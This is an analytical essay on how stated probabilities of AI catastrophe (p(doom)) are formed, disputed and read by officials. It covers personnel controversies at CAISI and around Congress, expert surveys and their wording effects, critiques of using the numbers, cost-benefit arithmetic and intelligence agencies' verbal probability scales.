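In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. ABC News reported that he was "hired and then fired within days". According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported in February that the president had told every agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, after it refused to allow the military unrestricted use of its technology.

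A Commerce Department official described the change more gently in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, the department had selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding.

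The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had properly started the job, but not necessarily about the reason, because Commerce gave none. Later events make Commerce's version somewhat harder to accept as the whole story. Fall resigned after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary. In April the department had praised him as the scientific leader that CAISI needed. If it knew then that he was a stopgap, it gave up a director without having a permanent replacement, which suggests some urgency about removing Burns. This is an inference, and the department has neither confirmed nor denied the Post's explanation in its published statements.

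Some in government worked with Anthropic without being disqualified for it. Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model at the time.

### The fellows in Congress

Another dispute was about who paid researchers' salaries. In October 2023, Politico published an investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and had close links to effective altruism. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Schumer's three main partners on AI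 legislation, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing plan for AI companies, had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other groups also pay them. The critics complained about undisclosed interests. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

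The funder and Horizon rejected most of this. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that money was the motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied on the fellows' behalf that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and included people who disagreed about them. Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policy and that senior aides supervised his fellow. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

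Bordelon documented the money and placements well and named most of the critics. He also found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". This seems to conflict with the claim about screening, although the same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The evidence for influence is weaker. It includes an Open Philanthropy web page saying fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. Bordelon did not identify any clause that a fellow put into a bill, or any senator whose position a fellow changed.

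One episode in the investigation shows how an ordinary policy habit can look like stealth advocacy. Jeff Alstott is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy. He emailed a licensing proposal to several people at another philanthropic network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the document wasn't final. Lobbyists often circulate drafts discreetly, but a researcher would expect a scientist's proposal to carry its author's name.

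Later coverage tended to be harsher. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner repeated the charge of EA ties in 2025 in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By then, Horizon had operated separately from Open Philanthropy for years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy had described Horizon as a pipeline of "tech-savvy public servants".

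### Credence, movement and employer

People often discuss these cases as one story about "doomers" in government, but the objections were different.

| Case | Stated credence | Membership of a movement | Former employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2024 | Prominent in press coverage; not among the reported staff objections | Main reported objection, from at least two anonymous sources | OpenAI; not a reported objection |
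| Burns, 2026 | Not a reported objection | Not a reported objection | Anthropic was the reason, according to the Washington Post; Commerce gave no reason |
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | No fellow's figure reported | Main charge, made through their funder; documents and named critics | One fellow came from OpenAI |

A stated credence is the easiest of the three to defend. It is an opinion about the world, so a critic can ask for the reasoning behind it and the researcher can revise it. A suspicious official can also check whether the researcher's test results differ from those of other laboratories. A credence of 50 per cent is poor evidence of a closed mind, since it is as far as possible from certainty in either direction. It sounds extreme because most people's figure is far lower.

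Belonging to a movement raises a suspicion of loyalty to it, which is harder to answer. Critics of the Horizon fellows feared that people with a shared funder and outlook would push in the same direction even if none of them did anything improper, and no fellow can disprove that alone. Raji told Bordelon that the EA network was "so homogenous in their ideology", while Horizon said its fellows disagreed. A survey of the fellows' views would have been more useful than either statement.

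Conflicts of interest involving a former employer have established remedies. Officials can sell their shares, and US ethics rules generally keep a new federal employee off specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorises it. Recusal would be awkward for a director of CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models, but deputies could handle those tests. Neither these remedies nor a promise not to favour Anthropic would help if the objection to Burns came from hostility to the company, as the Post's account suggests, because he would still have worked there.

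In practice, a researcher's predictions, movement ties and employer are often related. Researchers who think a catastrophe is likely often join the movement that takes it seriously and work at the companies where they think they can prevent it. Someone who learns one of these facts will guess at the others. The Daily Beast did something like this when it presented a reported objection to Christiano's associations as a mutiny over his prediction.

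### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Social scientists have tested whether scientists lose trust when they take public positions. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a finding about carbon dioxide, through a warning about risks and a general call for action, to support for a specific policy. Participants rated his credibility about equally high for five of the posts, including one that called for limits on emissions from coal plants, and lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the posts.

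The nuclear result suggests that people object to particular policies rather than to advocacy itself, though one unpopular proposal is weak evidence for a general rule. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Lindsey Beall, Kotcher and colleagues also varied the topic, testing statements about flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather on 2,453 American adults. Advocating a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. Much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

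Partisan endorsements do more damage. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) told a randomly selected portion of 4,260 Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. This greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in Nature, lowered their trust in scientists in general, and made them substantially less likely to request Nature's articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

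*Politicized Scientists* (2024), by Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg, studied individual academics rather than institutions. About 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated fictional academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Participants found the neutral academics most credible. The stronger the posts in either direction, the less people trusted the academic's research and wanted to read it, especially if they held opposing politics.

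Scientists who take a political side may lose less trust if they separate their findings from their opinions. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (2024), Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler showed Germans news interviews in which a scientist reported findings and took a side on school closures, domestic flights or the shooting of wolves. In some versions, the scientist separated the findings from their political opinion, while in others they presented the policy as what science required. People distrusted scientists who disagreed with them, but somewhat less when the scientist separated findings from opinion.

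None of these experiments tested a stated p(doom). The nearest equivalent is the post about climate risks in Kotcher's experiment, which did no measurable harm to the scientist's credibility. On this evidence, stating a p(doom) should damage a researcher's credibility less than a partisan label does, as long as listeners don't treat the number as a partisan label. By 2026 "Anthropic" was close to being a partisan label in Washington, and that fits the reported reason for Burns's removal better than anything he had published.

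### From the public to officials

Most participants were members of the public judging a stranger after reading a few lines, and none of the studies sampled legislators or civil servants. Unlike the participants, an official who works with a scientist for months can see whether the scientist's reports are fair. Congressional offices also deliberately hire people with known politics. Both facts suggest that having published opinions does less lasting harm than the experimental results imply, at least for people who get the job.

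Getting appointed may be harder than the averages imply. A survey experiment measures the mean rating across thousands of people, so a scientist whom most of them trust scores well. But one senior official's objection can block an appointment, even if everyone else likes the candidate. Officials also have to think about how a choice will look to others. An official who doesn't mind a 50 per cent credence may still reject the person who stated it, to avoid having to explain the number to Congress or the press. The closest the studies come to this kind of professional audience is the sample of 135 journalists in *Politicized Scientists*, which is too small to settle much.

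## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe mean?

An official who has to explain a researcher's probability estimate to Congress needs to know which event it refers to, by when, and on what assumptions. A p(doom) figure alone specifies none of these. The Daily Beast got the event wrong when it reported Christiano's 50 per cent, and a reader could just as easily get the time span or the assumptions wrong.

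### The event, the time span and the conditions

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, posted his own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe on X and set off an argument well beyond AI circles. Axios reported it alongside older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 estimate from Yoshua Bengio.

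| Speaker | Credence | Event | Time span in these reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Bengio | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None |

Amodei's 25 per cent is the highest estimate, but it covers any outcome in which things go very badly, including those short of extinction. It is therefore only an upper limit on the probability he gives to extinction, and he may think extinction less likely than Hinton does. Bengio's "catastrophic" could mean almost anything from severe but temporary harm to human extinction.

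Only Hubinger's estimate comes with a time span, and it didn't survive long. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly as saying ">10% within the next decade". A few lines later she calls this the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". To see how much difference that makes, suppose the risk is the same every year. If h is the yearly risk, humanity's chance of getting through ten years is (1 − h)¹⁰. Setting that to 90 per cent gives

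h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05 per cent a year.

At that rate, the risk between Hubinger's post and the end of 2030 is about 4.4 per cent. The article, which criticised people for careless use of such numbers, therefore more than doubled the risk that Hubinger's claim implies.

Nobody can tell whether Hubinger or Hinton is more pessimistic without knowing what period Hinton meant. By the same arithmetic, a risk of 1.05 per cent a year adds up to about 27 per cent over thirty years, so Hubinger is more pessimistic if Hinton meant thirty years, but they roughly agree if he meant ten.

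Assuming a constant yearly risk is useful for comparing numbers, but few people who worry about AI think the risk is constant. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. On that view, the risk is close to zero now and rises steeply if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Most of the risk over a ten-year period could then fall in the last few years.

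Many stated probabilities also depend on a condition that listeners may miss. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it "without more robust alignment". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) He did not say how likely anyone was to build it that way. To turn a conditional probability into an overall forecast, a speaker has to multiply it by the chance that the condition comes true.

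Suppose a researcher, Asha, thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if someone does. If she ignores all other routes to catastrophe, her probability of catastrophe for the decade is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent. Her colleague Ben also says 12 per cent, but he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. They then assess a treaty that would lower the chance of anyone building superintelligence by 20 percentage points, and a research programme that would lower the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it by 10 points.

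| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30% | 15% |
| Overall credence | 12% | 12% |
| Reduction from the treaty | 6 points | 3 points |
| Reduction from the research programme | 4 points | 8 points |

Asha should prefer the treaty, and Ben should prefer the research. But they would give the same answer to a senator who asked for their p(doom), and the senator might reasonably conclude that they agreed about policy.

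### What panels of experts say

Surveys can specify the same event and time span for every respondent. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

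| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A campaigner could quote the 10 per cent and a lobbyist the 0.08 per cent from the same panel. The threshold for a disaster matters even more. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent.

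Combining the two rows of the table into one forecast would require the probability of rapid progress, and the institute has had trouble reporting a similar figure. Its first report on the panel presented one result as an ordinary probability, but the institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of a future poll, not a 23 per cent probability that most of the panel would choose that scenario. An expert could be sure that exactly 23 per cent would choose it, and therefore sure that most would not.

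*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a different group of experts. The 272 experts were questioned in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. On average, they put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would do catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carried on as usual. They gave 18 of the 24 risks on the list at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

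Most of the gap between 21.5 per cent and LEAP's 1 per cent or less probably comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. The Delphi study's definition included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

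The age of an estimate matters too. In the nine months to spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who stated a probability in 2023, as Bengio did, may no longer believe it.

### How much the wording matters

People who say "AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" are usually citing a survey from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They used three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave each respondent one at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's organisers, sets them out:

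| Cause and time span in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. The organisers conclude only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5 per cent or more, and they concede that it isn't clear how much of this is literal extinction.

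The answers also varied widely around the median. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the first version. Their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk then put the question to 241 language models, whose answers varied much less, with a median of 10 per cent and a middle 90 per cent ranging from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources, so their answers are hardly independent judgements. But a legislative aide who asks a chatbot for the odds could easily conclude that the experts agree.

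Other changes in wording have had larger effects. In an experiment that AI Impacts describes, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found this effect and doubts it would hold widely. Wording also affects the other half of Asha's sum, the chance that someone builds very powerful AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in the 2023 survey moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour rather than "high-level machine intelligence".

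Who is asked also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly altered version of the first question before hearing any speakers. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on AI extinction are not typical, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

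Some social scientists would rather not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risks, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction conceals how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a researcher can put extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

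### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all of these extinction estimates. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. But they say that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that an expert's estimate of 10 per cent is not a justification unless the expert can explain where the figure came from.

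Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

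A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit Earth in recorded history, but scientists can estimate the odds because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of the unknowns in AI, which are about technology and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not be evidence of whether people could control such an AI.

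Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although they were paid to persuade each other.

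Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of good judgement about rare disasters. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. If events of every probability are equally common, the rival's average Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence.

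The trillion figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000 questions, still more than anyone will answer in a career. The argument also applies mainly to disputes between tiny probabilities. If someone habitually says 10 per cent about things that happen 1 per cent of the time, a few hundred forecasts will reveal the error. But those forecasts only test the person's accuracy on questions that resemble the ones already settled, and the question of extinction does not resemble them.

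Evidence since then mostly supports them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risks. So nobody can yet use forecasters' track records to choose between the estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent.

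The results give less support to another of their suggestions, that anyone who uses the numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

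Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and among AI safety researchers a high p(doom) can be a way of showing commitment. AI Impacts partly addresses this concern for its own survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as the other respondents. This makes it unlikely that the result came from a higher response rate among worried researchers, but AI researchers as a group may still overestimate the power of AI.

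Even some of the people who give these probabilities doubt their value. Axios reported that Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026) asks "why not just make up a number" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### What officials can do without a reliable number

Officials have to make decisions in the meantime, and AI Impacts argues that every policy is a bet on somebody's guess about the future. A legislature that rejects a safety rule as too expensive has acted as if the danger were below some level, even if nobody stated that level. Narayanan and Kapoor make such guesses too, writing that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts about such an unprecedented event are so unreliable. Their best defence is probably one they give in a note, that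 the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. People who think the danger is real may well reject that principle.

That reply makes guessing unavoidable, but it doesn't make any particular guess accurate. A more practical reply is that many measures are worthwhile whether the true risk is 1 per cent or 20. By the usual rule of cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth its cost when

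p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the fraction of that probability the measure removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the measure. Take an invented catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A testing scheme costs $0.5 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk. A long pause in AI development costs $500 billion and removes half of it.

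| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of testing (cost: $0.5 billion) | Expected benefit of the pause (cost: $500 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $1,000 billion |

Testing is worth its cost in every row, so two officials whose risk estimates differ by a factor of twenty can both vote for it. The pause breaks even only when the risk reaches 10 per cent, so an official who thinks the risk is 1 per cent should vote against it. People who want the most expensive policies therefore have the greatest need for a defensible estimate of the risk.

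Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but they want those policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the testing scheme costs $0.5 billion and returns $0.1 billion, so it fails that stricter standard unless it has other benefits, such as finding ordinary security flaws.

The rule works poorly when the loss is enormous. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives the case for mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The 0.1 per cent is the total drop, p × r in the formula, which he multiplies by the number of people alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, the order of magnitude US regulators use, lowering the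 chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth about $83 million. People could claim that almost any conference, fellowship or research grant does that much, and nobody could disprove it.

If the loss also includes everyone who might ever be born, it has no obvious limit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They add that the problem remains without counting future generations, because with billions of living people at stake, even a 1 per cent risk seems to justify drastic measures, including stopping AI development altogether.

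A partial answer is that r can be negative. If a measure might raise the risk, for instance by driving AI development into countries with weaker regulation, the enormous loss counts just as heavily against it. The rule therefore doesn't approve everything, but officials' decisions would still depend on whether a tiny, unmeasurable effect is positive or negative. They could require evidence that a measure reduces the risk before multiplying its estimated effect by eight billion lives.

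Officials can compare measures against the same catastrophe without knowing its probability. The probability and the loss are the same for every measure, so they cancel out, and only the risk reduction per dollar matters. In the example above, testing removes twenty times as much risk per dollar as the pause does, whatever anyone's p(doom) is. Officials do need a probability when they decide whether to take the money from hospitals or flood defences.

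## How do officials read numerical probabilities?

Governments were working with probabilities long before anyone was asked for their p(doom), but they usually expressed them in words. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

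Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for a classified CIA journal. His remedy was an early form of estimative language, a set of verbal terms to which an official body assigns fixed probability ranges. "Almost certain" would mean 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probably not" would mean 30, give or take about 10. His chart had only five steps because he and a colleague had tried eleven and decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Kent reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

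Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this was true and wrote "I deplore it". According to the CIA's later note on the essay, his efforts to quantify judgements did not prevail.

According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with expressing probabilities as percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. By 2015 its guidance said that it "does not condone" them (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). Opponents worry that a figure such as 65 per cent makes a guess look like a measurement, while supporters reply that the figure is at least clear, even though it may be wrong.

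### The official scales

The agencies eventually adopted something close to Kent's chart after a notorious mistake. In October 2002 they produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and the search after the invasion found none. The National Intelligence University says the estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. Partly because of the estimate, Congress ordered reviewers in 2004 to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly.

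The current US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets out its "Probability Yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

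| US (ICD 203) | UK (PHIA yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
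| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and Christiano's 50 per cent would fall into one. Allies can also define the same words differently. In NATO's 2016 doctrine, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces in part, "highly likely" means more than 90 per cent. Britain, a NATO member, uses it to mean 80 to 90 per cent.

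PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might think a figure like 55 per cent is more precise than it is. British Defence Intelligence uses the yardstick in its public updates on the war in Ukraine, as it explains in *Communicating probability*. American analysts may be less diligent about using theirs. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the US scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts seldom consult it, partly because much of their best work goes out in emails and phone calls.

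### A 10 per cent risk of extinction

If an agency concluded that there was a 10 per cent risk of AI causing human extinction, American analysts would have to call this "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", and British ones would call it "highly unlikely". But an airline would ground an aircraft that it thought had a 10 per cent chance of crashing on its next flight.

The popular aircraft comparison is not quite fair, because it compares the risk of a single flight with a risk that people usually spread over a decade or more. An airliner that makes 2,000 flights a year and has a 10 per cent chance of crashing within ten years has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of crashing on any one flight. Passengers would board it without noticing anything wrong, but a regulator who knew the figure would still ground it, because the risk is far higher than is normal in commercial aviation.

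The scales measure only probability, not severity. This is reasonable, since a forecaster should give the same odds on a coin toss whatever people have bet on it, but it causes trouble when a reader takes the word as advice. In ordinary speech "very unlikely" often means "don't worry about it", which is sensible advice about a delayed train but would be reckless about extinction. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, yet an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. He thought the only remedy was to use a few more words. ICD 203 tells analysts to take particular care over alternative explanations and outcomes when an improbable event could have a high impact, but it keeps the same word for a 10 per cent chance whatever the impact.

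Readers may try to adjust for severity themselves. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that people interpret vague probability words differently depending on how severe the consequences are. That may be a good instinct, but it means "very unlikely" no longer conveys the range the agency intended.

British emergency planners score severity separately from likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gives each risk one score for likelihood and another for impact, both up to 5, and plots them on a grid. The top likelihood score starts at 25 per cent, and each score covers chances five times greater than the one below, so a 10 per cent chance would score 4. The government could therefore describe a 10 per cent risk as "highly unlikely" in an intelligence report and give it the second-highest likelihood score in a planning document.

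A hazard can get onto the planners' list with a far lower probability. According to an official paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), it needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. If the 10 per cent is for a decade and the risk is the same every year, the five-year figure is about 5 per cent, roughly a thousand times the threshold. Extinction caused by AI might still be left out for other reasons. Planners discount "highly unlikely variations" of each risk before they score it, and the 2023 register discussed AI alongside slow-moving "chronic" risks, which it did not plot on the grid.

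Some decisions also need finer distinctions than a single word allows. The American "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent. In the earlier invented example, a $500 billion pause in AI development was worth its cost only if the risk reached 10 per cent, so an official given only that phrase could not tell whether to support the pause. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* also analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the terms recommended for intelligence analysts consistently made them less accurate.

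### Experiments on words and numbers

People can misread probability words even when a published scale defines them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's conversion table, and the other always saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 per cent of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, rising to 40 per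 cent when people saw the numbers.

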